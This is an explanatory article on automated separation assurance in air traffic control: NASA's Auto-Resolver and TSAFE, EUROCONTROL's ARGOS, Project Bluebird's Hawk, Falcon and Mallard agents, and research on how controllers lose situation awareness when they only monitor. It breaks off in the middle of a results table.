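# Over-reliance and loss of skill among air traffic controllers when automation keeps aircraft apart

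## How controllers keep aircraft apart and which parts can be automated

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least a set distance apart, a task called separation assurance, mostly by watching a radar display and talking to pilots. Software already helps with parts of this work, and engineers have designed and tested systems that could do nearly all of it, including sending instructions to aircraft. In these designs, a controller usually stays at the display to monitor the software and step in when it fails. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long doubted that people can take back a job at short notice once they no longer do it, and since the 1990s they have tested this with controllers in simulators. How well a controller can take over depends heavily on which part of the job the software does.

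### The rules and the routine

Aviation authorities divide controlled airspace into blocks called sectors, each with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling, and put one controller or a small team in charge of each. En route sectors cover the cruising part of a flight, while terminal sectors cover the climb away from an airport and the approach to one. The controller issues clearances, which permit pilots to fly a stated route at a stated altitude, and can amend them by telling the pilot to turn, climb, descend or change speed. At the sector's edge, the controller hands the aircraft over to the next sector's controller.

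The usual en route minimum is 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically. Either is enough, so one airliner may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, sets the exact figures in an order that its controllers must follow. The order's section *Radar Separation* requires 5 miles below about 60,000 feet and 10 miles above that, and allows 3 miles in some lower airspace with good radar coverage. Wake turbulence can raise the horizontal minimum to as much as 8 miles for a small aircraft behind a very large, slow one. The section *Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that.

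The FAA also requires controllers in ordinary en route airspace to keep aircraft at least 2.5 miles inside their sector boundary, half the minimum separation, unless they have coordinated with the controller on the other side.

A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the minimum. It is not a collision, but it can leave little time to prevent one. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute and cover the last 5 in about 19 seconds.

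Controllers work well ahead of the traffic, in a cycle. They scan the display, where each aircraft appears as a symbol with a few lines of text giving its identity, altitude and speed. They project the paths forward and look for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft predicted to pass too close to each other. They then choose a remedy that also suits the surrounding traffic, since a turn that clears one conflict can create another. They give the instruction, usually by voice radio, and the pilot reads it back. They check that the aircraft does as instructed and go back to scanning. In a busy sector, many of these cycles run at once, each at a different point.

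Conflicts are harder to predict than they look because two aircraft on crossing paths can be closest after one has passed the crossing point. Suppose one aircraft flies east at 8 nautical miles a minute and another flies north at 7, at the same altitude, towards the same crossing point. The eastbound aircraft has 80 miles to go and the northbound one 76. After ten minutes the eastbound aircraft is over the crossing point and the other is 6 miles short of it. That gap looks legal, but it keeps shrinking, and about 22 seconds later it is down to about 4.5 miles. In general, if **r** is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and **v** its relative velocity, the smallest distance between them is |**r** × **v**| ÷ |**v**|, provided both hold course and speed. *Conflict Detection*, an article in the online aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, works through a similar case, in which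 a gap of exactly 5 miles keeps closing after the crossing point and the controller has to act. Controllers rule out most pairs by altitude and judge the rest by eye and experience, without doing this arithmetic at the display. A computer can do the calculation for every pair, including all 190 pairs in a sector with 20 aircraft.

### The aids already in use

Three kinds of device back up the controller's own predictions, and they come into play at different distances from trouble.

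The conflict probe predicts conflicts furthest ahead, usually by minutes. According to the FAA's *Decision Support Tools*, the American version combines flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks into an expected path for each aircraft, then compares the paths. A red alert means a predicted gap of 5 nautical miles or less, and a yellow alert means one between 5 and about 12, according to the FAA glossary text in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*. In trial planning, the controller enters a possible change of route or altitude, and the software checks it for new conflicts before anyone speaks to the pilot.

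All of this depends on the plan stored in the computer. If a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude but is slow to enter the change, the probe keeps using the old plan. The FAA therefore requires controllers to make entries promptly and forbids them to use a predicted position in place of the radar position.

The short-term conflict alert, which US controllers call conflict alert, warns of conflicts that are closer in time. It relies mainly on radar tracks. Ground-based safety nets of this kind give up to two minutes' warning, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research. SKYbrary's *EUROCONTROL STCA Specification and Guidance Material* (2022) defines the alert as covering both potential infringements of the separation minimum and those that have already happened. A setting sensitive enough to catch every real conflict also produces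 false alerts, so designers have to compromise. The FAA's *Automation- En Route* requires controllers to evaluate each alert without delay and to act on it. They may also suppress the display of an alert for a particular pair of aircraft, which counts as stating that they have acted or will act.

The last device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS; the international term is ACAS), is on board the aircraft. It gives pilots traffic advisories and resolution advisories, and only resolution advisories call for a manoeuvre. The FAA's *TCAS Transition Program (TTP) Industry Alert Bulletin* (2002) describes the system as a backup to air traffic separation. According to the bulletin, pilots are expected to begin responding to a resolution advisory within 5 seconds, normally with a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute, and within 2.5 seconds if the advisory strengthens or reverses.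 When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends, and a pilot who does the opposite of what the advisory calls for cancels the protection for both aircraft.

The probe and the ground alert inform the controller, who decides what to do. Neither sends anything to an aircraft, and neither FAA section mentions the software proposing a remedy. SKYbrary describes a tactical tool that checks a pair of aircraft on request and may suggest a turn. A resolution advisory, by contrast, is close to a command in practice, although its formal definition in SKYbrary's *ACAS Resolution and Traffic Advisories* (2025) uses the word "recommending". The FAA allows pilots to decline an advisory only if following it would endanger the flight or if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. It also tells them not to manoeuvre against an advisory solely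 because a controller instructs them to.

The same bulletin warns that controllers may contradict an advisory because they don't know it has gone off. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the rule reproduced in PointSixtyFive's *TCAS RESOLUTION ADVISORIES* bars the controller from issuing instructions that contradict it. For those seconds, TCAS and the pilot, rather than the controller, are separating the aircraft.

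### Stages and levels of automation

The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, defines automation as a device or system that does all or part of a task that a person used to do. Because this definition is broad, researchers classify automation by the stage of the work it takes over and by how much control it leaves the person.

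The work of keeping aircraft apart is usually divided into four stages: gathering information (radar positions and flight plans), analysing it (projecting paths and finding pairs that will pass too close), deciding which aircraft should turn or climb, and acting by getting the instruction to the cockpit. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) put gathering and analysis on a single scale of automation. High automation on that scale includes filtering the display down to the relevant aircraft, computing the time until two of them meet, and showing the system's estimate of how reliable its data are.

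For the share of the decision, the standard reference is a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which both volumes reproduce.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Proposes one |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
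| 7 | Carries it out, then always reports |
| 8 | Reports afterwards only if asked |
| 9 | Reports afterwards only if it is programmed to in that case |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, with no regard to the human |

At level 1 the controller spots a conflict on the radar and works out a turn unaided. At level 4 the software displays one suggested turn, which the controller can pass on or ignore. At level 6 it displays the turn with a countdown, then sends it to the aircraft by data link (text messaging between ground and cockpit) unless the controller cancels it. At level 7 the software sends the turn first and shows it to the controller afterwards.

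Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the controller does nothing. If the controller is distracted at level 5, both aircraft stay on their old paths, but at level 6 the automation sends an instruction that nobody has checked.

A single level on Sheridan's scale can mislead. A conflict probe automates most of the analysis but none of the deciding, so it sits at level 1, alongside a bare radar screen. The National Research Council cautioned that the levels are qualitative and not a measurement. It also proposed that the more uncertain the result of an action is, the lower the level of automation should be. Handing an aircraft over to the next sector has a predictable result and can safely be automatic. The result of an instruction to turn is less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong.

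The National Research Council's two volumes are also somewhat at odds. In the first, published in 1997, the Council argued that a human must monitor the automation and step in when needed, because no designer can foresee every failure. In the second, a year later, it listed the weak points of skilled controllers, starting with monitoring for rare and unexpected events. The list also included extrapolating flight paths, which is a good argument for a conflict probe. The Council found that controllers are good at solving problems creatively when they have accurate information that stays in view. A system that solves the problems and leaves people to monitor it therefore automates work that controllers do well and gives them work they do poorly.

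### Five terms for what can go wrong

The research literature has several words for the effects of such a division, and writers do not always keep them apart.

*Situation awareness* is a controller's knowledge of where the aircraft are, what they are doing and where they will be shortly, and it is what the controller risks losing. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. The definition includes the failure rate because someone who seldom checks a device that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly.

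*Over-reliance* shows in a controller's actions, such as accepting a bad suggestion from the system or leaving two converging aircraft alone because no alert has appeared. It often follows from complacency, but a controller may also look carefully at the traffic, feel uneasy about it, and still defer to the software.

A controller is *out of the loop* when he or she has become slower or worse at noticing and correcting failures because of no longer doing the task. This can happen even to a conscientious controller who distrusts the automation, since much of what controllers know about their traffic comes from handling it. *Deskilling* is a slower process in which a skill declines, or a trainee never acquires it, because automation does the work that would exercise it. A controller who is only out of the loop still has the skill but lacks a current picture of the traffic, whereas a deskilled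 controller may handle the traffic badly even after studying that picture at length. An afternoon in a simulator can expose the missed conflicts and late interventions that come from being out of the loop, but it cannot show how five years of monitoring would affect a controller's skill.

### Free flight

Many of the experiments on controllers as monitors simulated free flight rather than automation on the ground. Under free flight, which the US aviation standards body RTCA proposed in 1995, pilots would choose their own routes and take on more of the responsibility for separation. In the most radical versions, as the National Research Council described them, pilots would be entirely responsible for separation, relying on cockpit traffic displays and collision avoidance equipment, and the controller would watch and intervene only when something went wrong.

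These studies of free flight, in which pilots keep their own aircraft apart, are relevant to automation because the controller is in much the same position. The National Research Council argued that a perceived loss of authority may have the same consequences for the design of the controller's workstation whether the authority passes to pilots or to machines. However, ground software can display a turn before ordering it, whereas a pilot in free flight may turn without warning, so these studies may overstate how hard it is to monitor a well-designed automated system.

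### US practice in late 2026

In 1997 the National Research Council called air traffic control largely manual, with some automation such as conflict warnings. That description is still fair for separation in the United States.

The FAA launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, traffic and controller staffing, to predict congestion (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). FAA specialists pass its scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. By 10 November, when the agency extended SMART to all 22 en route centres, it credited the system with helping to reroute 180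 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each.

The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the software as a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The "potential conflicts" it says the software will identify seem to be clashes of schedule, weather and capacity, mostly before departure, rather than two aircraft converging in a sector. The head of the company that builds SMART told NPR, in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, that the software's users are traffic managers, who look after the airspace as a whole and can refuse its suggestions. SMART therefore gives advice on routes and timing at around level 4 on Sheridan's scale.

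Three days after the expansion, a nationwide ground stop held up flights for more than four hours. The agency ruled out SMART as the cause, and officials pointed to ageing equipment (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

Most recently, on 1 December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines, that the tool runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, and that controllers keep authority over separation (MeriTalk, *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*). The controllers' union had no part in designing or testing SMART and said at the launch that it could not speak to the effect on its members' work (TPR, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). At the December hearing, Representative Rick Larsen said that if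 SMART really left controllers' procedures alone, the aviation unions should be confirming it, and that lawmakers were hearing the opposite. Representative Hank Johnson pressed for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready to expand, and Bedford did not name any.

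## How automated separation systems work and what they leave to the controller

The conflict probes and alerts in US control centres leave the choice of manoeuvre to the controller. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California have tested software that chooses the manoeuvre and sends the instruction to the aircraft by data link. The software follows the Advanced Airspace Concept, which Heinz Erzberger of Ames first set out in 2001, and is the best documented design of its kind. Ames ran a version with people at the displays in August 2012. *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes that version in enough detail to trace how it handles a conflict.

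### The Advanced Airspace Concept

The simulation covered four stages of NextGen, the US programme to modernise air traffic control. Seven FAA front-line managers, one recently retired, took part. Five each controlled a high-altitude sector of Cleveland's airspace, and two acted as supervisors.

| Stage | Aircraft with data link | Who resolves conflicts | Traffic level (aircraft per sector) |
|---|---|---|---|
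| Baseline | None | Controller, with a conflict probe, by voice | 18 |
| Minimum | 25% | Controller, with trial planning, by voice | 22 |
| Moderate | 50% | Controller, who can call up software suggestions and send them by data link | 27 |
| Maximum | All | Software, within limits; controller handles the exceptions | 36 |

In the first three stages, the controller remained responsible for separation and only the tools improved. Responsibilities changed in the Maximum stage. That stage had twice the traffic of the Baseline stage but no more losses of separation.

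Two programs shared the work in the Maximum stage, and which one acted depended on the time left before the predicted loss of separation. The Auto-Resolver handled conflicts more than three minutes away and worked out a complete new path, including the point where the aircraft would rejoin its original route. Tech Briefs describes an option in Erzberger's software, the Multi Resolver, that tries to find a horizontal, a vertical and a speed manoeuvre for each of the two aircraft, for a total of up to six candidates. The software normally picks the one that causes the least delay, but rules favouring one aircraft or one type of manoeuvre can override that choice.

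TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment) handled conflicts less than three minutes away. Some conflicts come to light that late even with good surveillance, because software cannot precisely predict, for example, how an aircraft will climb. TSAFE gave the aircraft only a new heading to hold, which was meant to keep it clear for a few minutes while the Auto-Resolver found a full route. When two minutes or less remained, TSAFE's instruction went to the aircraft automatically.

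The software normally looked ten minutes ahead, or five for an aircraft that had left its planned path. It flagged pairs due to pass within 5.9 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, which left a margin above the 5-mile minimum. The vertical threshold was 1,500 feet for climbing and descending aircraft.

Each predicted conflict appeared in a list on the controller's display, beside a small box whose colour showed the software's progress in resolving it. An empty box meant the software was not yet working on the conflict, usually because the loss of separation was more than eight minutes away. White meant the software was looking for a solution, green that it had found one, and cyan that it had sent the solution to the aircraft. Yellow meant the controller had to deal with the conflict.

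The software could send a new route only if the change involved less than 90 seconds of delay, 60 degrees of turn, 2,200 feet of altitude and 50 knots of speed. If it found no solution within these limits, a box turned yellow. The altitude limit fits the way controllers usually stack traffic, with opposite streams at alternate levels 1,000 feet apart. The software could move an aircraft 2,000 feet to the next level for its direction without anyone's approval, but not 4,000 feet.

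### Two conflicts, step by step

Suppose two airliners are level at 35,000 feet, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute. One is flying east and is 69 miles from the point where their paths cross, and the other is flying north and is 65 miles from it. If neither changes course, they will be within 5 miles of each other in eight minutes and pass less than 3 miles apart.

The pair has been in the list for a minute or two with an empty box, which now turns white. The software tries a detour that takes the eastbound aircraft 25 degrees to the right for 25 miles, then back to its original track at the same angle. The detour adds 4.7 miles, or 35 seconds, and its sharpest turn, in the middle, is 50 degrees. The northbound aircraft crosses first, and the two are just over 6 miles apart at their closest point. Everything is within the limits, so the box turns green and then cyan as the route goes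 to the cockpit, without any action by the controller, who may not have looked.

Suppose two eastbound aircraft at 35,000 feet are converging on the same route, seven minutes from a loss of separation. Because of other traffic, neither can safely turn or change speed. The nearest free level is 31,000 feet. A descent of 4,000 feet is nearly twice what the software may order, so the box turns yellow and the full labels of both aircraft appear in yellow on the radar display.

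The limits apply only to the software, so the controller can order the descent. It might be better to move a third aircraft, perhaps one at 33,000 feet, to free a nearer level. To think of that, the controller has to know what the surrounding traffic is doing, but the yellow labels mark only the two aircraft in conflict.

If the controller does nothing, TSAFE activates when less than three minutes remain and sends its headings at two minutes. But the aircraft that prevented a turn earlier are probably still close by, and TSAFE keeps its headings clear of other traffic only where that is possible. Conflicts that the Auto-Resolver can't solve because the sector is crowded are therefore likely to be hard for TSAFE as well.

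### The controller's remaining work

The controller's main duties in the Maximum stage were to supervise the software and resolve the conflicts it flagged. The software also transferred aircraft between sectors and sent crews instructions to change radio frequency, so a flight could cross a sector without any action by the controller.

Controllers could block TSAFE from sending a turn and handle the conflict themselves. If they let the turn go ahead, the software later sent the aircraft a route back to its original course. Controllers who blocked the turn and issued their own presumably had to return the aircraft to its course as well.

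The automation therefore operated at several levels of Sheridan's ten-level scale at the same time. The Auto-Resolver's routine solutions were at about level 7, since the software acted and the display showed the result. TSAFE was closer to level 6, because the controller had a short time to veto the turn. Conflicts marked with a yellow box were at level 4 or lower. A controller with several conflicts in the list had to keep track of which ones the software would resolve on its own.

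A controller who blocks a TSAFE turn also takes over the conflict with very little time left to resolve it. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each are 37 miles apart two minutes before they lose separation. If one of them turns 30 degrees at that point, they pass 9.6 miles apart. If it turns a minute later, they pass 5.4 miles apart, and if it waits another 30 seconds, only 3.4. These figures leave out the time the controller needs to see the problem, choose a heading and speak, and the time the crew needs to respond.

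### Who answers for a missed conflict

The controller and the automation were jointly responsible for separation in the Maximum stage, but NASA would not hold a controller accountable for a loss of separation if the automation had never detected the conflict, never alerted the controller or never issued a TSAFE advisory. As Mercer and colleagues word the rule, any one of these failures was enough.

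The rule looks reasonable given how many pairs of aircraft there are to check. A sector with 18 aircraft has 153 pairs, and one with 36 has 630. Nobody can check 630 pairs by eye, and it would be unfair to blame a controller for missing a conflict that the software also missed.

In ordinary practice, the controller who is accountable for a conflict also follows the traffic and gives the instructions. The 2012 design separates accountability from these tasks by holding the controller responsible only for conflicts the software flags. When the software misses a conflict, the controller is not blamed, but the aircraft are no safer. The controller still has the authority and means to turn an aircraft, and may be the last person on the ground who could prevent a loss of separation, but has no particular reason to look at that pair. When the software flags a conflict late, the controller is accountable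 for it but may have neither the time nor the picture of the traffic needed to solve it.

In a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) argues that controllers must be able to intervene in anything they are accountable for. Almost all the working controllers in de Rooij's experiments wanted to be able to take over any flight from the software. NASA's design partly meets that demand by letting controllers override TSAFE, but this is of little use to a controller who does not know that anything is wrong.

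The law also differs from NASA's rule. According to de Rooij, legal constraints currently rule out software that decides and acts alone, because the controller is still ultimately responsible. Peter Hendrickx heads development at a European control centre that wants such software. In his slides, *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, he expects liability to shift from operators to organisations and producers, and the legal test to change from negligence to a defect in the product.

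### Maastricht's division by flight

Hendrickx's centre, Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, belongs to EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. It handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. Its planned system, ARGOS (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System), would handle routine flights entirely, while the controller would handle complex ones with its help.

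EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) argues that a centre that automates one function after another for all its traffic is bound to reach a stage at which software makes most of the decisions and people monitor it. Maastricht hopes to skip that stage by automating everything at once in a restricted setting and then widening that setting. De Rooij compares this to driverless taxis, which operate only in certain parts of a city. The original idea for ARGOS was an even more restricted system that could control the traffic between one and three in the morning.

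The 2019 slides describe the controller as "barely in the loop" for routine flights, but not forced to monitor them. They point out that controllers already do not follow every aircraft all the time, and state that ARGOS will be able to bring the controller back into the loop when necessary. The plan depends heavily on that last claim, which the slides do not test.

The six-level scale that de Rooij reproduces from Europe's air traffic master plan shows the difference from NASA's design. The Maximum stage is close to level 3, at which a person supervises the automation and overrides its decisions where needed. Routine flights under ARGOS would be at level 4, where the software acts without drawing attention to each decision and requests supervision only when it has to go beyond a set scope. The European programme aims to reach level 4 by 2045.

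ARGOS follows rules that a controller would recognise. It tries to send each flight straight to its exit point, climb it as soon as possible and start its descent as late as possible, while keeping it inside the sector and in sequence at the exit. It also requires more space between aircraft the further ahead it predicts, presumably because predictions get worse with time. In the 2019 version, a solution had to leave 5 nautical miles between aircraft now, 5.5 at one minute ahead and 6.5 at eight minutes. In the later version that Hendrickx presents, the one-minute and eight-minute minimums rose to 6 and 8 nautical miles.

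The software also has to sort flights into routine and complex. Maastricht has been training a machine-learning model to do this, and the job may be harder there than elsewhere because 80% of its traffic is climbing or descending. De Rooij argues that the sorting need not be perfect if the only errors are routine flights given to the controller. These do little harm, but giving the software a complex flight could be harmful. A flight can also change category on the way, for example by becoming routine once it has finished its climb.

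Even when flights are sorted perfectly between the software and the controller, a flight handled by one can still conflict with a flight handled by the other. To solve such a conflict by hand, the controller must deal with an aircraft they have not been handling and may hardly have noticed. NASA's design does not divide flights this way, since every flight in the sector has the same status. In De Rooij's experiments on ways to divide flights, controllers preferred to keep flights that affect each other together, either all with the software or all with the controller.

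ARGOS is still in development. The 2019 slides include a concept of operations for 12 December 2028 that handles basic and complex traffic separately. The slides by Hendrickx show a working prototype, version 2.19. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, call ARGOS the closest any system has come to automating the controller's decisions, but note that it is not yet in operation. EUROCONTROL's plans for 2026 mention only exploring new technologies, including automation. Its *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would propose the best solutions to the controller and carry them out alone only under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

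### Project Bluebird's agents

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. Its software agents take the controller's place and issue clearances in a "digital twin", a computer simulation of UK airspace and the aircraft in it.

The project has formally assessed two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, talks with instructors and training materials. It works through a decision tree in which one set of rules resolves conflicts and another is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. Falcon uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of expert-derived rules. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points with an altitude at each, then repeatedly adjusts the plans, searching for a set that is safe,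 gets every aircraft to its agreed exit and adds as little extra distance as possible.

Carvell and colleagues tested both agents with the exercises that NATS uses to examine trainee controllers at the end of its five-month basic course. The agents had about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector, and the examination exercises stayed hidden, as they do for human trainees. Each agent then controlled three 30-minute simulations. Instructors watched and wrote reports that graded each competency on a four-point scale, and a certified assessor used them to reach an overall verdict. The tests took place in January and August 2025, and the team published the results in 2026.

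| Agent and test date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | Safety, controlling, planning, coordination |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass, so neither agent passed. Hawk improved a good deal between January and August, after its developers changed its logic in response to the assessors' comments. For example, some aircraft left the sector at the wrong level in January, but all of them met their agreed exit levels in August.

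The safety grades reflect more than whether aircraft stayed apart, because the NATS course requires trainees to *ensure* separation. This means giving clearances that stay safe even if no further instruction follows. If one aircraft has to climb through the level of another, a trainee first clears it to 1,000 feet below the other and lets it continue only when the two are safely apart. If the radio fails in the meantime, the aircraft stay separated. Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise, and the assessors' comments record that Hawk also kept aircraft apart throughout, but Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe clearance.

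NASA's 2012 simulation measured safety by counting losses of separation, and neither agent would have had any by that measure. The instructors' standard also covers risks that happened not to lead to losses, and three half-hour runs are too few to judge an agent by its losses alone.

The assessment covered only the basic course, which is the first part of a controller's training, and left out radio communication and human factors. Instructors also differed somewhat in how they graded the same run. At least seven of them independently graded each of 19 scenarios, which included both trainees and agents, and the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They graded the agents at least as consistently as the trainees. The agents controlled the traffic without a human partner, so the grades don't measure how well a controller could supervise an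 agent or take over from it.

Bluebird's third agent, Mallard, includes a plan for the takeover. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for airspace with fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane on either side. The two lanes are 7 nautical miles apart, and aircraft should stay within 1 mile of their lane, so two aircraft in opposite lanes keep at least 5 miles between them.

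Every few seconds, Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic several times, varying the wind and the pilots' response times. It also simulates losing radio contact with all aircraft for 15 minutes, which addresses the weakness the instructors found in Hawk and Falcon. When a simulation shows a conflict, Mallard goes through a ranked list of standard remedies, such as a change of lane, a descent or a climb, and simulates the whole sector again with each one in place. If a remedy creates a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that too, up to three changes deep, before it backtracks and tries another option. It accepts the first complete plan that is safe, even if a shorter route exists.

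If no combination works, Mallard finds a free level for each aircraft, sends both there at once and alerts the controller. In NASA's design, a yellow box appears while both aircraft are still on their conflicting paths, so the controller starts with more choices but has a deadline. A controller taking over from Mallard would find the aircraft already moving to separate levels, though perhaps at the wrong heights for their exits, and could spend the time working out what had gone wrong. This fallback needs free levels, which are least likely to be available in the crowded conditions where the search fails. Kent and colleagues count any use of it as a failure. So far they have tried Mallard on only a few of the training exercises, and it has not yet gone through the assessment that Hawk and Falcon took.

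## What controllers lose when they watch instead of control

A controller who takes over from software, or who solves a conflict it has flagged, needs to know what the rest of the sector is doing. Controllers call this knowledge "the picture", and they normally get much of it from handling the traffic. Researchers have used simulators to test how much of it controllers keep when they only watch. In some comparisons, controllers who only watched remembered less, took longer to find information or noticed conflicts later. These losses were clearest in heavy traffic. But the experiments were small, and several other comparisons showed no loss.

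### How giving instructions builds the picture

Suppose a flight at 35,000 feet has to descend to 31,000 feet, and another aircraft is about to cross its path at 33,000. The controller finds both aircraft on the display, compares their speeds and works out whether the first can get below the second before they cross. The controller then says the callsign and the new altitude, hears the pilot repeat them, types the altitude into the computer and looks back a minute later to check that the aircraft is descending. By then the controller has used the same few facts several times and expects the aircraft to be in a particular place. A controller who only watches the descent sees the altitude figures change but doesn't have to do any of these things.

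Memory research suggests that the difference between watching and controlling matters. *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) cites earlier experiments in which people remembered something better when they had done it themselves than when someone else had done it for them. Rantanen's master's thesis, *The Effect of Active and Passive Control* (1993), describes experiments from 1990 in which people who expected to carry out instructions remembered them better than people who expected to recite them, even when the researchers then asked for a recitation.

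Controllers also seem to remember more than laboratory results would predict. In a 1963 experiment modelled on air traffic control, people tracking meaningless items that kept changing made mistakes with only two or three at once. The psychologist Neville Moray saw controllers manage far more than that. According to Rantanen, Moray's explanation was that by handling the flights, controllers in a sense generate the information they have to remember. Controllers can also better predict what an aircraft will do when they have just given it an instruction, whereas someone who is only monitoring has to allow for whatever the pilot might decide.

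Willems and Truitt, however, interpret three studies from 1993 and 1994 as support for the view that a lighter workload can maintain or even improve a controller's thinking, despite the loss of contact with the task. The studies examined what happened when controllers stopped using paper flight progress strips, on which they note the details of each flight. A controller with less to write has more time to look at the traffic. But writing on a strip mostly records a decision the controller has already made, while automated separation takes away the decision itself, so the results may not apply to it.

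### The out-of-the-loop effect

The usual reference for the out-of-the-loop effect is *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* by Endsley and Kiris (1995), though Rantanen was already writing about how to keep controllers in the loop two years earlier. Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules) and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure.

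People who watch automation may lose awareness of the situation because they find it hard to stay alert or stop checking a system they trust. Automation can also change the feedback they get from the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause in their experiment was the shift from active to passive processing, in which a person watching a decision does less with the information than a person making it. The amount of control people kept also affected how much awareness they lost. If passive processing is the main cause, telling controllers to pay attention will not solve the problem, because a controller who watches closely still has no decision to make.

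Wickens and Kessel had already found a similar effect in a 1979 experiment, where people noticed faults in a tracking task better when they steered by hand than when they watched an automatic system steer. They attributed this partly to the feel of the control, which air traffic controllers never have, so the result is weaker evidence about them than it first appears.

### How researchers measure the picture

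To test recall, researchers stop the simulation, hide the traffic information and ask controllers where each aircraft was and what it was doing. But a controller with a working display has little need to memorise it, and part of the skill is discarding old information quickly. In a 1996 study that Willems and Truitt cite, controllers often could not give an aircraft's exact altitude but did know whether it was higher than another aircraft. A controller who understands the traffic well can therefore still score poorly on recall.

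Timed questions avoid this because the display stays on. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, the researcher asks a question, such as which of two named flights is higher, and measures how long the controller takes to answer. Controllers answer quickly if they already know or know where to look. A slow answer can mean that the controller had to search, or that they saw no reason to hurry.

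Researchers can also ask controllers to rate their own awareness after a session. These ratings are easy to collect and indicate how confident a controller feels, which matters because a confident controller may not double-check or ask for help. However, they are not evidence that the confidence is justified, because a controller who has overlooked an aircraft does not know it and so has no reason to give a lower score.

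### Memory for the traffic

Rantanen tested recall in 21 students in the last two courses of an air traffic control programme at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Each student took part in two simulations of the airspace around Daytona Beach, five days apart, both with 19 aircraft. In one, the student directed the arrivals and departures. In the other, the aircraft followed published routes designed to keep them apart, and the student only watched for deviations. One group directed traffic first, and the other group watched first.

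After about 20 minutes, Rantanen paused the simulation, had the students turn their backs to the display and asked them to mark the aircraft on a paper map. A position counted as correct within 5 nautical miles, an altitude within 1,000 feet, a heading within 10 degrees and a speed within 10 knots. The students correctly recalled 37.3% of these details after controlling and 31.1% after watching, a small but statistically significant difference.

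Most of the difference came from headings, where the students scored 20.4% after controlling and 9.5% after watching. Scores for position, altitude and speed did not differ significantly. Controllers assign headings to direct aircraft towards the runway, so remembering their own instructions should help them recall headings in particular. But one of the two groups left far more headings blank after watching, and blanks were counted as misses.

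Active control gave students no advantage when they then had to predict the traffic two minutes ahead, a task closer to what controllers use the picture for. It also did not help the four professional controllers in a pilot study, although four people are too few to show anything but a very large effect. The test was demanding, with about ten aircraft on the display and up to ten minutes of writing. Rantanen concluded that there was not enough evidence to accept or reject the idea that active control improves memory.

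### Awareness in heavy traffic

Willems and Truitt, working for the FAA, tested 16 working controllers from 12 US en route centres. All used the same fictional sector, which they learned in four 40-minute practice sessions. Each then did four half-hour runs, controlling in one light-traffic run and one heavy-traffic run, and monitoring in the other two. An aircraft entered the sector about every two minutes in light traffic and every minute in heavy traffic.

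In the monitoring runs, the controllers watched recorded traffic that an expert had controlled. The aircraft kept clear of each other, handoffs happened automatically, and the controllers spoke to no pilots. Besides watching, they only had to answer calls on a landline, which the researchers also used to ask six timed questions in each run. Half the questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was flying faster, and half were about the future, such as which would reach a certain point first. After each run, the controllers saw the aircraft symbols without their labels and had to match each label to its symbol.

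| Measure | Light traffic, controlling | Light traffic, monitoring | Heavy traffic, controlling | Heavy traffic, monitoring |
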